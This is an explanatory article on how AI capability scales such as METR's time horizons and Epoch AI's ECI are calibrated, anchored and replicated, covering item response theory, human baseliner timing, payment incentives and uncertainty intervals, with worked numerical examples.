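# Calibrating and replicating the scales that rank AI systems by task difficulty

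## What a capability scale is, and what it means to calibrate and replicate one

A capability scale is a rule that gives each AI system a number for the difficulty of the tasks it can do. Researchers build such scales from reference tasks, whose difficulty they have either fixed in advance or estimated, and place each system according to its successes and failures on those tasks. METR, a research non-profit, measures a task's difficulty by the time skilled people need to do it. It reports each system's "time horizon", the length of task at which the system succeeds half the time. Epoch AI, a research organisation, infers difficulty from AI systems' scores and publishes the result as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ADeLe framework rates difficulty from the task itself, using written rubrics for 18 kinds of demand.

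Many people see charts drawn from these scales. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that METR's chart informs disputes over investment and policy and helped stir the campaign for slower AI development. Much therefore depends on whether the numbers mean what readers think they mean, and whether measuring again would produce the same results. Calibration addresses what the numbers mean by tying them to something outside the scale, such as human working time, and checking that this link holds along the whole scale. Replication is the attempt to obtain the same numbers a second time.

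The older instrument is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score, usually the percentage correct. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when its scores no longer separate the leading AI systems statistically and lie close to the highest level that any system has reached. The study examined 60 language benchmarks and found nearly half of them saturated, the older ones more often. Its saturation index, which runs from 0 to 1, compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best system with the statistical error of the scores. To keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating the comparison, Akhtar and colleagues compute that error as if each benchmark had only the square root of its actual number of questions. If the two systems score 95% and 94% on a benchmark of 10,000 questions, the error is computed for 100 questions and the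 index is 0.91, in the highest class of saturation. With all 10,000 questions in the formula, the index falls below 0.001. When they used the full number of questions for every benchmark, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same class. The finding that nearly half are saturated therefore depends much more on the choice of formula than the ranking does.

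Percentage scores also mean different things on different benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the early language models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was far more capable. Two strong systems of different ability would both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense. And if two systems have never been tested on the same benchmark, their scores can't be compared directly. Evaluators therefore put tasks and AI systems on one scale.

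### The logistic model and its free zero and unit

The usual tool comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that educational testers developed to estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together, from right and wrong answers. In its common form the model has an ability C for each AI system, and a difficulty D and a slope a for each task:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

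With C = 2, D = 1 and a = 1, the chance of success is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%. An AI system whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time, whatever the slope. The slope determines how sharply the chance of success changes around that point. If a is 3 instead of 1, the 73% becomes 95%. Ho and colleagues apply the same curve to whole benchmarks, with the benchmark score in place of the probability, so a steep slope means that a benchmark's tasks are all similarly difficult.

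The prediction depends only on the product a(C − D), so test results cannot determine the scale's zero or its unit. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty shifts the zero. The system above then has C = 12 against D = 11, but the difference is still 1 and the chance of success is still 73%. Doubling every C and D and halving every slope changes the unit. This gives C = 4, D = 2 and a = 0.5, and the product is still 1. All these versions fit the results equally well, however many results we collect.

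The designers of a scale have to choose its zero and unit. They do this with an anchor, which is a task, an AI system or a group of people whose value they set and against which all other values are measured. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at about 2.7. Epoch later chose a different zero and unit for the ECI, and the same system now scores 150, as Lewis (2026) notes in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*. The choice need not affect results derived from the scale. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services on a scale of this type, reports that neither the zero nor the unit affects the index.

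Physical units began in the same way. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) note in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that the metre started as an agreed fraction of the distance from the North Pole to the equator, and that temperature scales rest on familiar reference points such as freezing and boiling water. An anchor is arbitrary in this harmless sense, but which uses of the numbers are valid is a separate question.

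### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, sorts AI measurements by a classification that goes back to the psychologist S. S. Stevens. The classification distinguishes scales by which changes to the numbers leave their meaning intact.

Finishing places in a race form an ordinal scale. They give the order of the runners but not the gaps between them, so any relabelling that keeps the order works equally well. Temperature in degrees Celsius is an interval scale, because the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is a convention. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 68 and 50. Running times and lengths form ratio scales, which have a true zero, so a value that is twice another is still twice as large in any unit. Temperature in kelvin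 is also a ratio scale, because it is measured from absolute zero.

Perrier lists an ability score from item response theory as an interval scale with an arbitrary zero. On such a scale, we can compare the differences between scores. Ho and colleagues put GPT-4 at 1.60, o1-mini at 2.16 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The step from GPT-4 to o1-mini is about half the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and that proportion stays the same if we change the zero or the unit. The ratio of GPT-5's score to GPT-4's, however, depends on where the zero is. It is 1.66 on these numbers and 1.09 if we add 10 to each.

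Lewis doubts that even the steps mean anything, because he thinks the assumed curve, rather than the data, sets their size. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% is one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% is two. Other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark scores just as well but would assign different sizes to the same gains. Without the assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, the scale gives only the order of the AI systems.

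Lewis himself gives a partial answer. If all tasks share one slope (a Rasch model), one more unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. The intervals are then equal, but only in terms of the odds of solving test tasks. Skill in the field those tasks represent could be related to those odds by almost any rising curve. A pupil with six right answers out of ten is probably better at mathematics than one with four, but hardly 50% better. The objection therefore matters less for a claim like "System A is more capable than system B", which needs only an ordinal scale, than for "Progress sped up in 2024", which needs equal intervals that the data alone cannot provide.

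Some designers aim for a ratio scale, which has a true zero. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) describes a test in which an item's difficulty depends on a language model that serves as the reference machine, and suggests a way to check for a ratio scale. Changing the reference machine should multiply every ability by the same constant, just as converting from kelvin to rankine (an absolute scale with Fahrenheit-sized degrees) multiplies every temperature by the same constant. It should not add an offset, as converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit does. The line relating the two sets of abilities must therefore pass through zero. A high correlation is not enough, since Celsius and Fahrenheit readings also correlate perfectly.

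### Anchoring in an outside quantity

A benchmark with a difficulty of 0 makes values comparable and leaves them hard to interpret. Few people know what an ability of 2.65 permits an AI system to do. METR's method goes further and expresses ability in a quantity with a meaning of its own. Nguyen and Fithian, who use the name "capability anchoring" for this, break it into three steps:

1. Estimate the difficulty of every task and the ability of every AI system together, from the record of successes and failures.
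2. Fit a curve that relates the estimated difficulties to an outside quantity known for each task, such as the minutes that skilled people need.
3. Find the difficulty at which an AI system has an even chance of success, and read the matching outside quantity off the curve.

Suppose the second step yields D = 0.5 × log₂(minutes) − 2, so that a task with four times the working time is one unit harder. An AI system with C = 1 has an even chance of success at difficulty 1, which corresponds to 64-minute tasks. If we add 10 to every ability and difficulty, the fitted line becomes D = 0.5 × log₂(minutes) + 8 and the system's ability becomes 11, but the answer is still 64 minutes. The answer therefore does not depend on the scale's arbitrary zero, and likewise does not depend on its arbitrary unit. It does depend on the convention of using an even chance. If we require success in 80% of attempts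 instead, the same system (with a = 1) gets a value of about 9 minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian name a precedent from schools, the Lexile Framework, which measures readers and texts in the same unit. Its designers estimated the difficulty of 262 reading questions from pupils' answers. They found that a passage's sentence length and word rarity predicted those difficulties with a correlation of 0.97 after statistical corrections. They then anchored the scale by assigning 200 Lexiles to text from seven beginners' primers and 1200 to text from an encyclopedia, so one Lexile is a thousandth of the distance between the two. A reader rated at 1000 Lexiles is expected to understand 75% of a text rated at 1000 Lexiles.

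The designers also checked where the formula did not fit by comparing it with 1,780 questions from nine published tests. It did not fit poetry, recipes, menus or shopping lists, so they confined the scale to continuous prose, where the uncorrected correlation averaged 0.84. This part of calibration is easy to neglect because the formula gives a number even for texts it does not fit.

Nguyen and Fithian ask whether the outside quantity predicts difficulty for AI systems at all, and whether it does so equally well across the scale. If difficulty barely rose between 5 and 20 minutes, an AI system could move from 5 to 20 with hardly any gain in ability, while the same fourfold rise elsewhere on the scale would reflect a real advance. The ECI avoids this risk because it uses no outside quantity. That lets Epoch combine many benchmarks, but Nguyen and Fithian say it also makes the index less interpretable.

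When a scale is anchored to a group of people, every value on it depends on who those people are. Romero and colleagues object that AI researchers often take whoever is easy to get, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowd workers, and then report a comparison with "humans". They consider working hours a more meaningful unit than benchmark percentages, but point out that software engineers are a very particular sample. They propose calibrating against the population of the whole world, whose performance they have to extrapolate from limited data with the help of language models. METR's measurements likewise depend as much on its baseliners, the people it pays to attempt reference tasks while being timed, as on the tasks.

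### Recomputation, reanalysis and re-measurement

People use the word "replication" for procedures that differ greatly in what they hold fixed, and so in the errors they can find.

| Procedure | Held fixed | Changed | Errors it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Data and method | The person or program doing the calculation | Coding slips, wrong data files, misreported figures |
| Reanalysis | Data | Curve, weights, exclusions and other statistical choices | Results that depend on one such choice |
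| Re-measurement | The question under study | Tasks, baseliners, test set-up or team | Unrepresentative tasks or people, faulty timing or scoring |

Recomputing the results with the original code will reveal a published figure that does not match the code's output, but it will also repeat any mistake in the code. Finding such a mistake requires reading the code closely or writing a new program to the same specification.

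The boundary between the first two procedures is not always clear in practice. Nguyen and Fithian write that they reproduce METR's chart from its public data, but add in a footnote that they used a variant in which all AI systems share one slope. Strictly, that is a reanalysis. A close match shows that the result holds under a different model, which a recomputation could not show, but it leaves open whether METR's original program had a fault. METR has also repeated the analysis on new sets of tasks. On one of these, video understanding, it found only a weak link between the time humans need for a task and AI success, which refitting the software tasks could not have revealed.

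Baseliner speed is the clearest example of why the distinction matters. If the people METR timed were half as fast as the professionals readers have in mind, every task length would be twice what it should be, and so would every time horizon. A recomputation would return exactly the same doubled values, and a reanalysis with a more flexible curve would return values close to them, perhaps with a better fit. Only new timings of people recruited differently could expose the error, because a second team that hired from the same pool would reproduce it.

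### Random error and shared error

Random error scatters repeated measurements of the same thing around an average, and more data reduce it. A reader who answers different Lexile questions on different days gets results with a standard deviation of about 70 Lexiles. If the errors are independent, the mean of four such tests has a standard deviation of about 35. An error in setting the scale, however, is shared by everyone measured. If the designers had picked unusually difficult encyclopedia articles for their upper anchor, every reader above the level of the primers would score too low, the best readers by the most, and further tests would give the same wrong values more precisely.

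Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that evaluators of AI treat too much of their error as random. Classical test theory treats a score as true ability plus noise that averages out to zero. They contend that scores in AI evaluation also shift with the wording of the question, settings such as the sampling temperature (which controls how varied the answers are), and the instructions that surround the task. Most benchmarks have only one wording per question, so repeated runs don't remove its effect. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if repeated attempts by one AI system at one task in the METR data were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures. The actual share is 83%, which suggests that the attempts are dependent. Ten runs on one task therefore give much less information than single runs on ten tasks.

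If a shift due to wording or settings affects one AI system but not another, it distorts their order. The slow baseliners imagined above would instead introduce an error shared by every system, so two systems with true time horizons of one and four hours would appear to have horizons of two and eight. Their order and ratio would still be right, so the growth rate would be too, but the claim that the better system can handle a full working day would be wrong by a factor of two. If the shared error varies along the scale, for instance because the baseliners were slow only on long tasks, it distorts the growth rate as well.

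Statistical corrections mostly address random error. *The Price of Intelligence* finds that the error in its capability estimates differs widely between AI systems, and it pulls the least precise estimates towards the average for systems that went on sale in the same month. This adjustment would not remove an error shared by all the estimates. Comparing two scales could also fail to reveal such an error if both scales had it. For example, METR's time horizons and the ECI both show faster progress from 2024, and many readers take this as evidence that each scale confirms the other. Lewis suggests that both scales may have moved at about that time to tasks that separate AI systems more sharply, which would make measured progress speed up on both.

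## Timing people on reference tasks

METR's scale measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, so its calibration depends on how METR timed them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which METR later applied to a larger set of tasks. A time horizon of two hours refers to how long tasks take people, not the AI system, which is usually several times faster on the tasks it completes.

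### From timed attempts to a time horizon

The original set had 170 tasks from three suites, and METR fixed their lengths in different ways.

| Suite | Tasks | Human time | Baseliners | Source of the human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | METR employees | Three or four timings per task |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | External contractors | Successful attempts for 76 tasks, estimates for 21 |
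| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | External contractors | Fixed at 8 hours |

The SWAA tasks are single steps in a developer's work, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. METR wrote them because GPT-3 and its predecessors failed every task longer than a minute, so longer tasks alone could not have placed those models on the scale. METR timed its employees on the tasks and stopped the clock as soon as they chose an answer.

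Most of the tasks that take people a minute or longer come from HCAST. One 9-minute task is to repair the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and write a script that does it. The baseliners were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computing environment as the AI systems and tried to reach a target score. METR recorded their screens and voices to prevent cheating, and threw out attempts that used a forbidden AI tool. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts.

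RE-Bench consists of machine learning research problems on which people were asked to get the best result they could, so there was no definite finish to time. METR therefore set the time at eight hours and measured the score instead. An AI system succeeds if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. If those scores are spread evenly around their average, about half of those people would have succeeded by this standard. The eight-hour label means something rather different for an HCAST task, where it is the time the successful people took, however many others failed.

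For the 21 HCAST tasks without usable timings, METR estimated the length from similar tasks and from trial runs under looser conditions. In the 228-task suite it introduced in January 2026, 29% of the lengths were estimates. Estimates can be wrong when the estimator imagines a worker who already knows the code. Kwa and colleagues timed people on six tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs whose lengths annotators had estimated. Four repairs labelled as under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two labelled as one to four hours took between two and three hours. The sample is tiny, and METR's estimators had trial runs to go by, but the results suggest that errors in estimated lengths may differ between short and long tasks.

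METR next had each AI system attempt every task about eight times, but has since reduced this to six, according to its regularly updated page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The AI system runs inside a scaffold, a program that executes its commands on a computer and returns the results. Each run counts as a success or a failure, so for tasks with graded scores, METR sets a threshold at human-level performance. When Kwa and colleagues used the graded scores directly, the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 59 minutes to nearly two hours. They preferred the stricter threshold because, on most tasks, an average score of one half is easier to reach than human-level performance in half the runs.

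The last step fits a logistic curve to each AI system's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the task's human time, h is the AI system's time horizon and b is the slope of its curve. The model resembles item response theory, but it uses the logarithm of human time as a task's difficulty instead of estimating difficulty from AI results, and it gives a slope to each AI system instead of each task. Each horizon therefore depends only on that system's own runs and the human times, while an ability score from item response theory can shift when other AI systems are added to the data. However, the model assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, which Nguyen and Fithian find does not hold between 2 and 30 minutes.

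In an invented example, three people complete a task in 2, 4 and 8 hours. The task's human time is the geometric mean, which is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, or 4 hours. A second task has a human time of 15 minutes. An AI system succeeds in two of eight runs on the 4-hour task and seven of eight on the 15-minute task.

1. The odds of success are 7 to 1 and 1 to 3. Their natural logarithms, the log-odds, are 1.946 and −1.099.
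2. Four doublings separate 15 minutes from 4 hours. The log-odds therefore fall by 3.045 / 4 = 0.761 per doubling, which is the slope b.
3. An even chance means log-odds of zero. Starting at 15 minutes, the curve gets there after 1.946 / 0.761 = 2.56 doublings.
4. The time horizon is 15 × 2^2.56, or about 88 minutes.

For an 80% chance the log-odds must be 1.386, which the same curve reaches at 25 minutes.

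The curve can pass through both points when there are two tasks, but not through all the points when there are 170. The regression therefore finds the h and b that make the recorded successes and failures most probable. Many tasks are variants of one another, so METR gives each task in a family of n a weight of 1/√n. Sixteen variants of one task then count as much as four unrelated tasks.

A curve with two free parameters can't fit the data everywhere. Thomas Kwa warns in a later note for METR that the 80% horizon is therefore not an independent measurement. If a new AI system does better than an older one on very long tasks and equally well on short ones, its fitted curve is flatter, and its 80% horizon can be lower even though it isn't worse at any task.

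### Failed attempts

The baseliners made 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and 286 succeeded. METR leaves failed attempts out when it calculates task lengths, which can considerably shorten a task's estimated length. Suppose five people try a task. Two finish, one after an hour and the other after four, and the other three give up after five hours. The geometric mean of the successful times is two hours, but the median completion time for the whole group would be more than five hours, because most of them had not finished by then.

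Medical researchers use survival analysis, a branch of statistics, to account for patients who are still alive when a study ends. The same method would count the three failures as evidence that the task takes more than five hours. Kwa accepts that this would increase the measured task lengths. Every AI system's horizon would then increase too, so in this respect METR's convention makes AI look weaker.

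METR's defence is that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. It encouraged baseliners to abandon tasks they were unlikely to finish in a reasonable time, and reviewers of the recordings saw people quit when the work seemed within their ability. Survival analysis normally assumes that people who drop out would have finished at about the same rate as those who stay. Someone who leaves for an easier task breaks that assumption, and survival analysis would treat their leaving as evidence that the original task was hard.

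The defence is reasonable for a single task, but it leaves a problem when comparing tasks of different lengths. The slowest people on a long task are the most likely to lose patience and give up, so the task's length is based on the times of faster people. If this happens more often as tasks get longer, METR's lengths underestimate long tasks more than short ones. The size of this effect is hard to determine without knowing why each person stopped.

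An AI system's failed attempts count towards its time horizon. When Kwa and colleagues treated the baseliners as one more AI system and counted their failures too, they got a 50% horizon of only about 1.5 hours. The baseliners, whose times set the scale, had completed much longer tasks, but in fewer than half of their attempts. GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes is longer than the baseliners'.

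The professionals' 1.5 hours reflect lost patience and poor matches between people and tasks as well as a lack of skill, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5 was a better software engineer than they were. But it does rule out a common reading of METR's chart, that an AI system with an eight-hour horizon is equal to a person given an eight-hour task. The eight hours is how long the task took people who finished it, and a person's chance of success on these tasks was well below one half.

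### Recruitment, prior knowledge and pay

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the human times are too poor to support the scale. METR recruited the HCAST baseliners mainly through its employees' professional networks. About 140 people made 563 attempts at the full collection, and Witkin estimates that the horizon study was left with about three successful timings per task. The 286 successes average between three and four per task if only tasks with measured times are counted. Witkin considers this sample too small and biased to generalise to software engineers, let alone to people in general.

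The small number of timings per task is the lesser problem. If individual times typically differ from a task's true average by a factor of two, the geometric mean of three is off by a factor of about 1.5, and over a hundred or so tasks these errors largely cancel. Kwa and colleagues tested this by multiplying each task's length by a random factor drawn from the observed spread of times, which had little effect on the trend. The results were also largely the same when they used only the best time on each task, only the worst, or only the baseliners whose ability they trusted most.

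None of these checks can correct for a bias that all the baseliners share. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge two such biases. Their baseliners were probably more skilled than the average software engineer, which shortens the measured times, but they also knew much less about the work than an employee would, which lengthens them.

The second effect can be very large. METR gave contractors five issues from its own code that its staff had already dealt with. On the four tasks with timings from both groups, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Another task was to write simple comments in ten files. A maintainer took under five minutes, while a contractor spent an hour and a half and got only a partial score. The AI systems failed this task in all of about 30 runs.

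The AI systems did about as well on these issues as the contractors' times would have predicted, and much worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted. This supports using outsiders' times to measure difficulty for AI. It also means a two-hour horizon may correspond to far less than two hours of work by someone who knows the project. METR now advises readers to think of the times as those of a new hire or a freelancer, and says its task lengths probably overestimate how long an expert would need. HCAST tasks require little background, so the gap there should be smaller than in METR's own code, but four timings from one project are too few to estimate how much smaller.

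Witkin also objects to how the baseliners were paid. They earned $50 to $100 an hour, so those who took longer earned more. He reports that anyone who completed a task received a bonus of half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time all baseliners spent on it, and that the fastest person received a bonus of the full rate multiplied by that average.

Suppose a baseliner earns $80 an hour and works on a task that takes four hours on average. If she finishes in three hours and is the fastest, she earns $240 in wages plus bonuses of $160 and $320, for a total of $720. If she stretches the work to five hours and someone else is faster, she earns $400 in wages and only the $160 bonus, for a total of $560. (Her delay also raises the average slightly, but this hardly changes the comparison.) Working slowly therefore costs money for anyone who might come first. Someone with no hope of coming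 first would earn another $160 by taking two extra hours, but could earn the same wages by spending those hours on the next task, with the chance of another bonus. Stretching out the work pays only if there is no next task, which may have been true for some baseliners, since the average baseliner attempted about four.

On these terms, the hourly wage was a weaker reason to work slowly than Witkin suggests. But the scheme gave people a reason to abandon hard tasks they would probably fail, because an hour on an easier task earned the same wage and probably a bonus. This would distort the number of failures more than the times of successful attempts, and METR leaves failed attempts out of its task lengths.

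Kwa estimates that different conventions for the human times could change the horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. He mentions the baseliners' skill (engineers at leading AI companies would be faster), how failed attempts are treated and the type of average. Using arithmetic instead of geometric means would by itself raise the averages by about 25%. In the example above, the arithmetic mean of 2, 4 and 8 hours is 4 hours and 40 minutes, one sixth more than the geometric mean of 4 hours. If every task's length rose by a sixth, the horizon would rise from 88 to 103 minutes.

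So 1.25 is closer to a minimum than to a maximum, and we can learn little from it about the much larger effect of prior knowledge. Kwa considers consistency more important than which choice is made, which is right for comparisons between AI systems that METR measured in the same way. Witkin's objection applies most strongly to anyone who takes the hours literally, as the time professionals in general would need.

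### Measuring AI against people's success rates

METR fixes the success rate at 50% or 80%, regardless of how often the human baseliners succeed. One alternative is to find the longest tasks on which an AI system is still more reliable than the baseliners. This requires fitting a logistic curve to the baseliners' successes and failures, as is done for the AI system. The horizon is then the task length at which the two curves cross.

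In METR's data, the baseliners' log-odds of success are about 2.55 − 0.385 × log₂(minutes), which means a 57% chance of success on one-hour tasks and 22% on 16-hour tasks. GPT-5's curve starts higher, falls more steeply, and crosses the human curve at 269 minutes, so GPT-5 is more reliable than the baseliners on tasks of up to about four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5, whose ordinary 50% horizon is 4 hours and 49 minutes, has a curve that crosses the human curve at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years.

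The absurd value comes from two nearly parallel lines. Both curves are straight when plotted as log-odds against the number of doublings in task length. At one minute, the line for Claude Opus 4.5 is about 0.72 above the human line, and the gap shrinks by roughly 0.0186 with each doubling. The lines therefore meet after 0.72 / 0.0186, or 38.7, doublings, at about 444 billion minutes. If the gap shrank by 0.03 per doubling instead, they would meet after 24 doublings, at about 32 years. A change of little more than 0.01 in one slope divides the answer by more than 25,000. The baseliners' slope is far less precise than that, and no task in the data is longer than a few dozen hours.

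Better-motivated people would change the answer even more. Suppose that half of them completed the 16-hour tasks, instead of 22%, and that the human line still started from the same point at one minute. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 then falls from 444 billion minutes to 35.9 minutes. The approximate success rates on the fitted curves show how this happens:

| Task length | Baseliners as measured | Claude Opus 4.5 | Baseliners if half succeed at 16 hours |
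|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 74% | 85% | 82% |
| 1 hour | 57% | 71% | 74% |
| 4 hours | 38% | 53% | 63% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 33% | 50% |

Claude Opus 4.5 beats the measured baseliners in every row. Against the stronger group, it is slightly ahead at 15 minutes and slightly behind at one hour, so the curves cross in between. The order of the AI systems also depends on the comparison group. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming, has a crossing point of 440 minutes against the measured baseliners, far below Claude's, but its crossing point of 39.4 minutes against the stronger group is narrowly ahead of Claude's.

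A horizon of this kind does address when AI will be as good as people at long tasks, which is what many people want to learn from METR's chart. But it needs trustworthy human success rates, and METR's payment scheme and its advice to give up make those rates the weakest part of the human data. The fixed 50% criterion doesn't use them, so if better pay only led more people to finish, at the same speed as those who finish now, METR's horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 wouldn't change. If better pay made everyone twice as fast, the horizon would halve, to about 2 hours and 25 minutes, which is a serious error but much smaller than a fall from 800,000 years to half an hour.

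### The shortage of long timed tasks

Long tasks are expensive to time. Based on the fitted human curve, a baseliner has a 22% chance of completing a 16-hour task, so three successful timings require about 14 attempts. If failed attempts last as long as successful ones, those attempts take about 220 hours and cost $11,000 to $22,000 at $50 to $100 an hour, before bonuses. By comparison, all the timed attempts in the original study totaled 2,529 hours.

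METR had few measured human times for its longest tasks. Before November 2026, it was using the suite of 228 tasks it had introduced that January. Of these, 31 had lengths of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those 31. Only five tasks in the whole suite were 16 hours or longer.

Relying on estimated task lengths creates an error shared across AI systems. If estimators assign ten hours to tasks that would take people five, every system that completes them gets too long a horizon. This inflates the strongest systems' horizons most, because weaker systems fail those tasks whatever length they are assigned. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that a consistent error in the lengths of long tasks could therefore mislead METR about how much progress sped up in 2025. Kwa agrees, but argues that even an error that varies with task length would hardly affect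 the long-run growth rate, because the longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest.

The small number of tasks also makes each horizon less certain, and repeated runs do not help much because they tend to end the same way. GPT-5 both succeeded and failed across runs on only about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. Suppose an AI system has a true success rate of 50% on 16-hour tasks, and either always or never succeeds on each one. If it were tested on five such tasks, there would be a 37.5% chance that it completed at most one or at least four, giving a measured success rate of 20% or less, or 80% or more.

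METR calculates its confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from its data, with repeats, and refitting the curve to each one. In a simple version that draws 228 tasks per sample, about one sample in eight includes two or fewer draws from the five longest tasks, which leaves almost no data to constrain the curve at the long end. METR's actual procedure, which also resamples families of tasks and individual runs, has the same problem.

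The intervals had already become very wide by the end of 2025. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR reported a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper end is 11 times the lower, whereas earlier intervals had typically extended by a factor of about two in each direction. Kwa writes that he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May. For AI systems this strong, the upper end of the interval depends almost entirely on the few tasks they still often fail. METR published the value for Mythos Preview with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. A value in that range is evidence that the AI system's ability exceeds what the tasks can measure, but it gives little information about by how much.

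Comparisons between AI systems are somewhat more reliable than the individual values, because the systems share part of the error. Even so, Kwa sees little point in caring whether a new system is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

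## Inferring difficulty from the scores of AI systems

The ECI doesn't require human completion times, which are expensive to collect for long tasks. Epoch AI infers both the difficulty of benchmarks and the abilities of AI systems from the systems' scores. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, first applied it to 1,324 scores from 179 AI systems on 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have had 6,802 scores, so about four fifths were missing.

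### Comparing two systems through a third

The method gets around these gaps by chaining comparisons. It gives each AI system one ability and each benchmark one difficulty and one slope, and the logistic curve turns these into expected scores. Suppose system P has taken only a maths benchmark and system R only a coding benchmark. Both scored 50%, but the benchmarks may differ in difficulty, so we can't yet say which system is better. System Q took both and scored 73% in maths and 27% in coding. If both slopes are 1, the comparison goes as follows:

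1. The log-odds of P's and Q's maths scores are 0 and about 1, so Q is one unit above P.
2. The log-odds of Q's and R's coding scores are about −1 and 0, so R is one unit above Q.
3. R is therefore two units above P. The curve also predicts the missing scores, which are 12% for P in coding and 88% for R in maths.

The example assumed values for the slopes, which a single linking system can't determine. Suppose that system S also took both benchmarks and scored 88% in maths and 38% in coding. Its log-odds are one unit above Q's in maths but only half a unit above in coding. The difference in ability is the same in both, so if the maths slope is 1, the coding slope must be 0.5. The gap between Q and R in coding now represents two units of ability, which puts R three units above P instead of two, even though neither P nor R has a new score.

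In the real data, many such chains connect any two systems, and they never give exactly the same result. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated all the parameters at once. With the WinoGrande benchmark as the anchor, they had 253 left to estimate (179 abilities, 37 difficulties and 37 slopes), or one for about every five scores.

### From least squares to credible intervals

The original method was least squares. A program started with all abilities and difficulties at 0 and all slopes at 1, then adjusted them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on large values. In cross-validation, which tests a fit on scores left out of the fitting, Ho and colleagues found a mean squared error of 0.0098, so a typical prediction missed by about ten percentage points.

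They also tried a curve made of straight lines, on which the score stays at 0% up to a certain ability, then rises steadily to 100% and stays there. It did as well as the logistic curve, with an error of 0.0095. This supports Lewis's objection that the assumed curve sets the size of the steps. The rise from 50% to 88% is twice as large as the rise from 27% to 50% on the logistic curve but only 1.65 times as large on a straight line, and the scores are too noisy to show which is right.

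Least squares also treats a miss of ten points in the same way at every score. A system expected to score 50% might well get 60% on another run, but one expected to score 99% has little room to vary. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a newer version of the fit that takes this into account. It models each score with a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, whose spread depends on the expected score m:

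standard deviation = 2s × √(m(1 − m))

Here s is the standard deviation of the benchmark's noise at an expected score of 50%, and the fit estimates it separately for each benchmark. If s is 10 percentage points, the standard deviation is 6 points at an expected score of 90% and 2 points at 99%. A noisy benchmark gets a large s, so it has less influence on the estimated abilities.

The new method is Bayesian, so it starts from priors, which are assumptions about how probable each value is before any scores are considered. The priors for ability and difficulty are flat across a very wide range. Those for the slopes and noise levels are lognormal, and the method uses all benchmarks together to estimate how widely these vary. A benchmark with few scores therefore gets a slope close to the typical one unless its own data clearly support a different slope. The method does not use release dates,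 developers or computing power.

The result is several thousand draws, each a complete set of abilities, difficulties and slopes that is plausible given the scores. Epoch AI publishes the average of a system's ability across the draws as its ECI, with a 90% credible interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile. In the original work, Ho and colleagues drew each error bar to the point where shifting the system's ability made the fit 5% worse, which doesn't correspond to any stated probability. The new intervals correspond to a 90% probability, but only if the model is right, including its assumption that each system has a single ability.

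### Two anchors without uncertainty

The raw numbers have no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI rescales every draw to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In terms of the raw abilities C, the conversion is

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C(Sonnet)) / (C(GPT-5) − C(Sonnet))

Suppose that in one draw Sonnet has a raw ability of 1.0, GPT-5 has 3.0 and a newer system has 3.5. The newer system's ECI is 130 + 20 × 2.5 / 2, or 155. In another draw, the three abilities are 0.8, 3.2 and 3.6, and the newer system's ECI is 153.3. Sonnet and GPT-5 get 130 and 150 in both draws, even though their raw abilities changed, because Epoch AI fixes their scores at those values. Their lack of uncertainty therefore doesn't mean that Epoch AI knows their abilities better than those of other systems.

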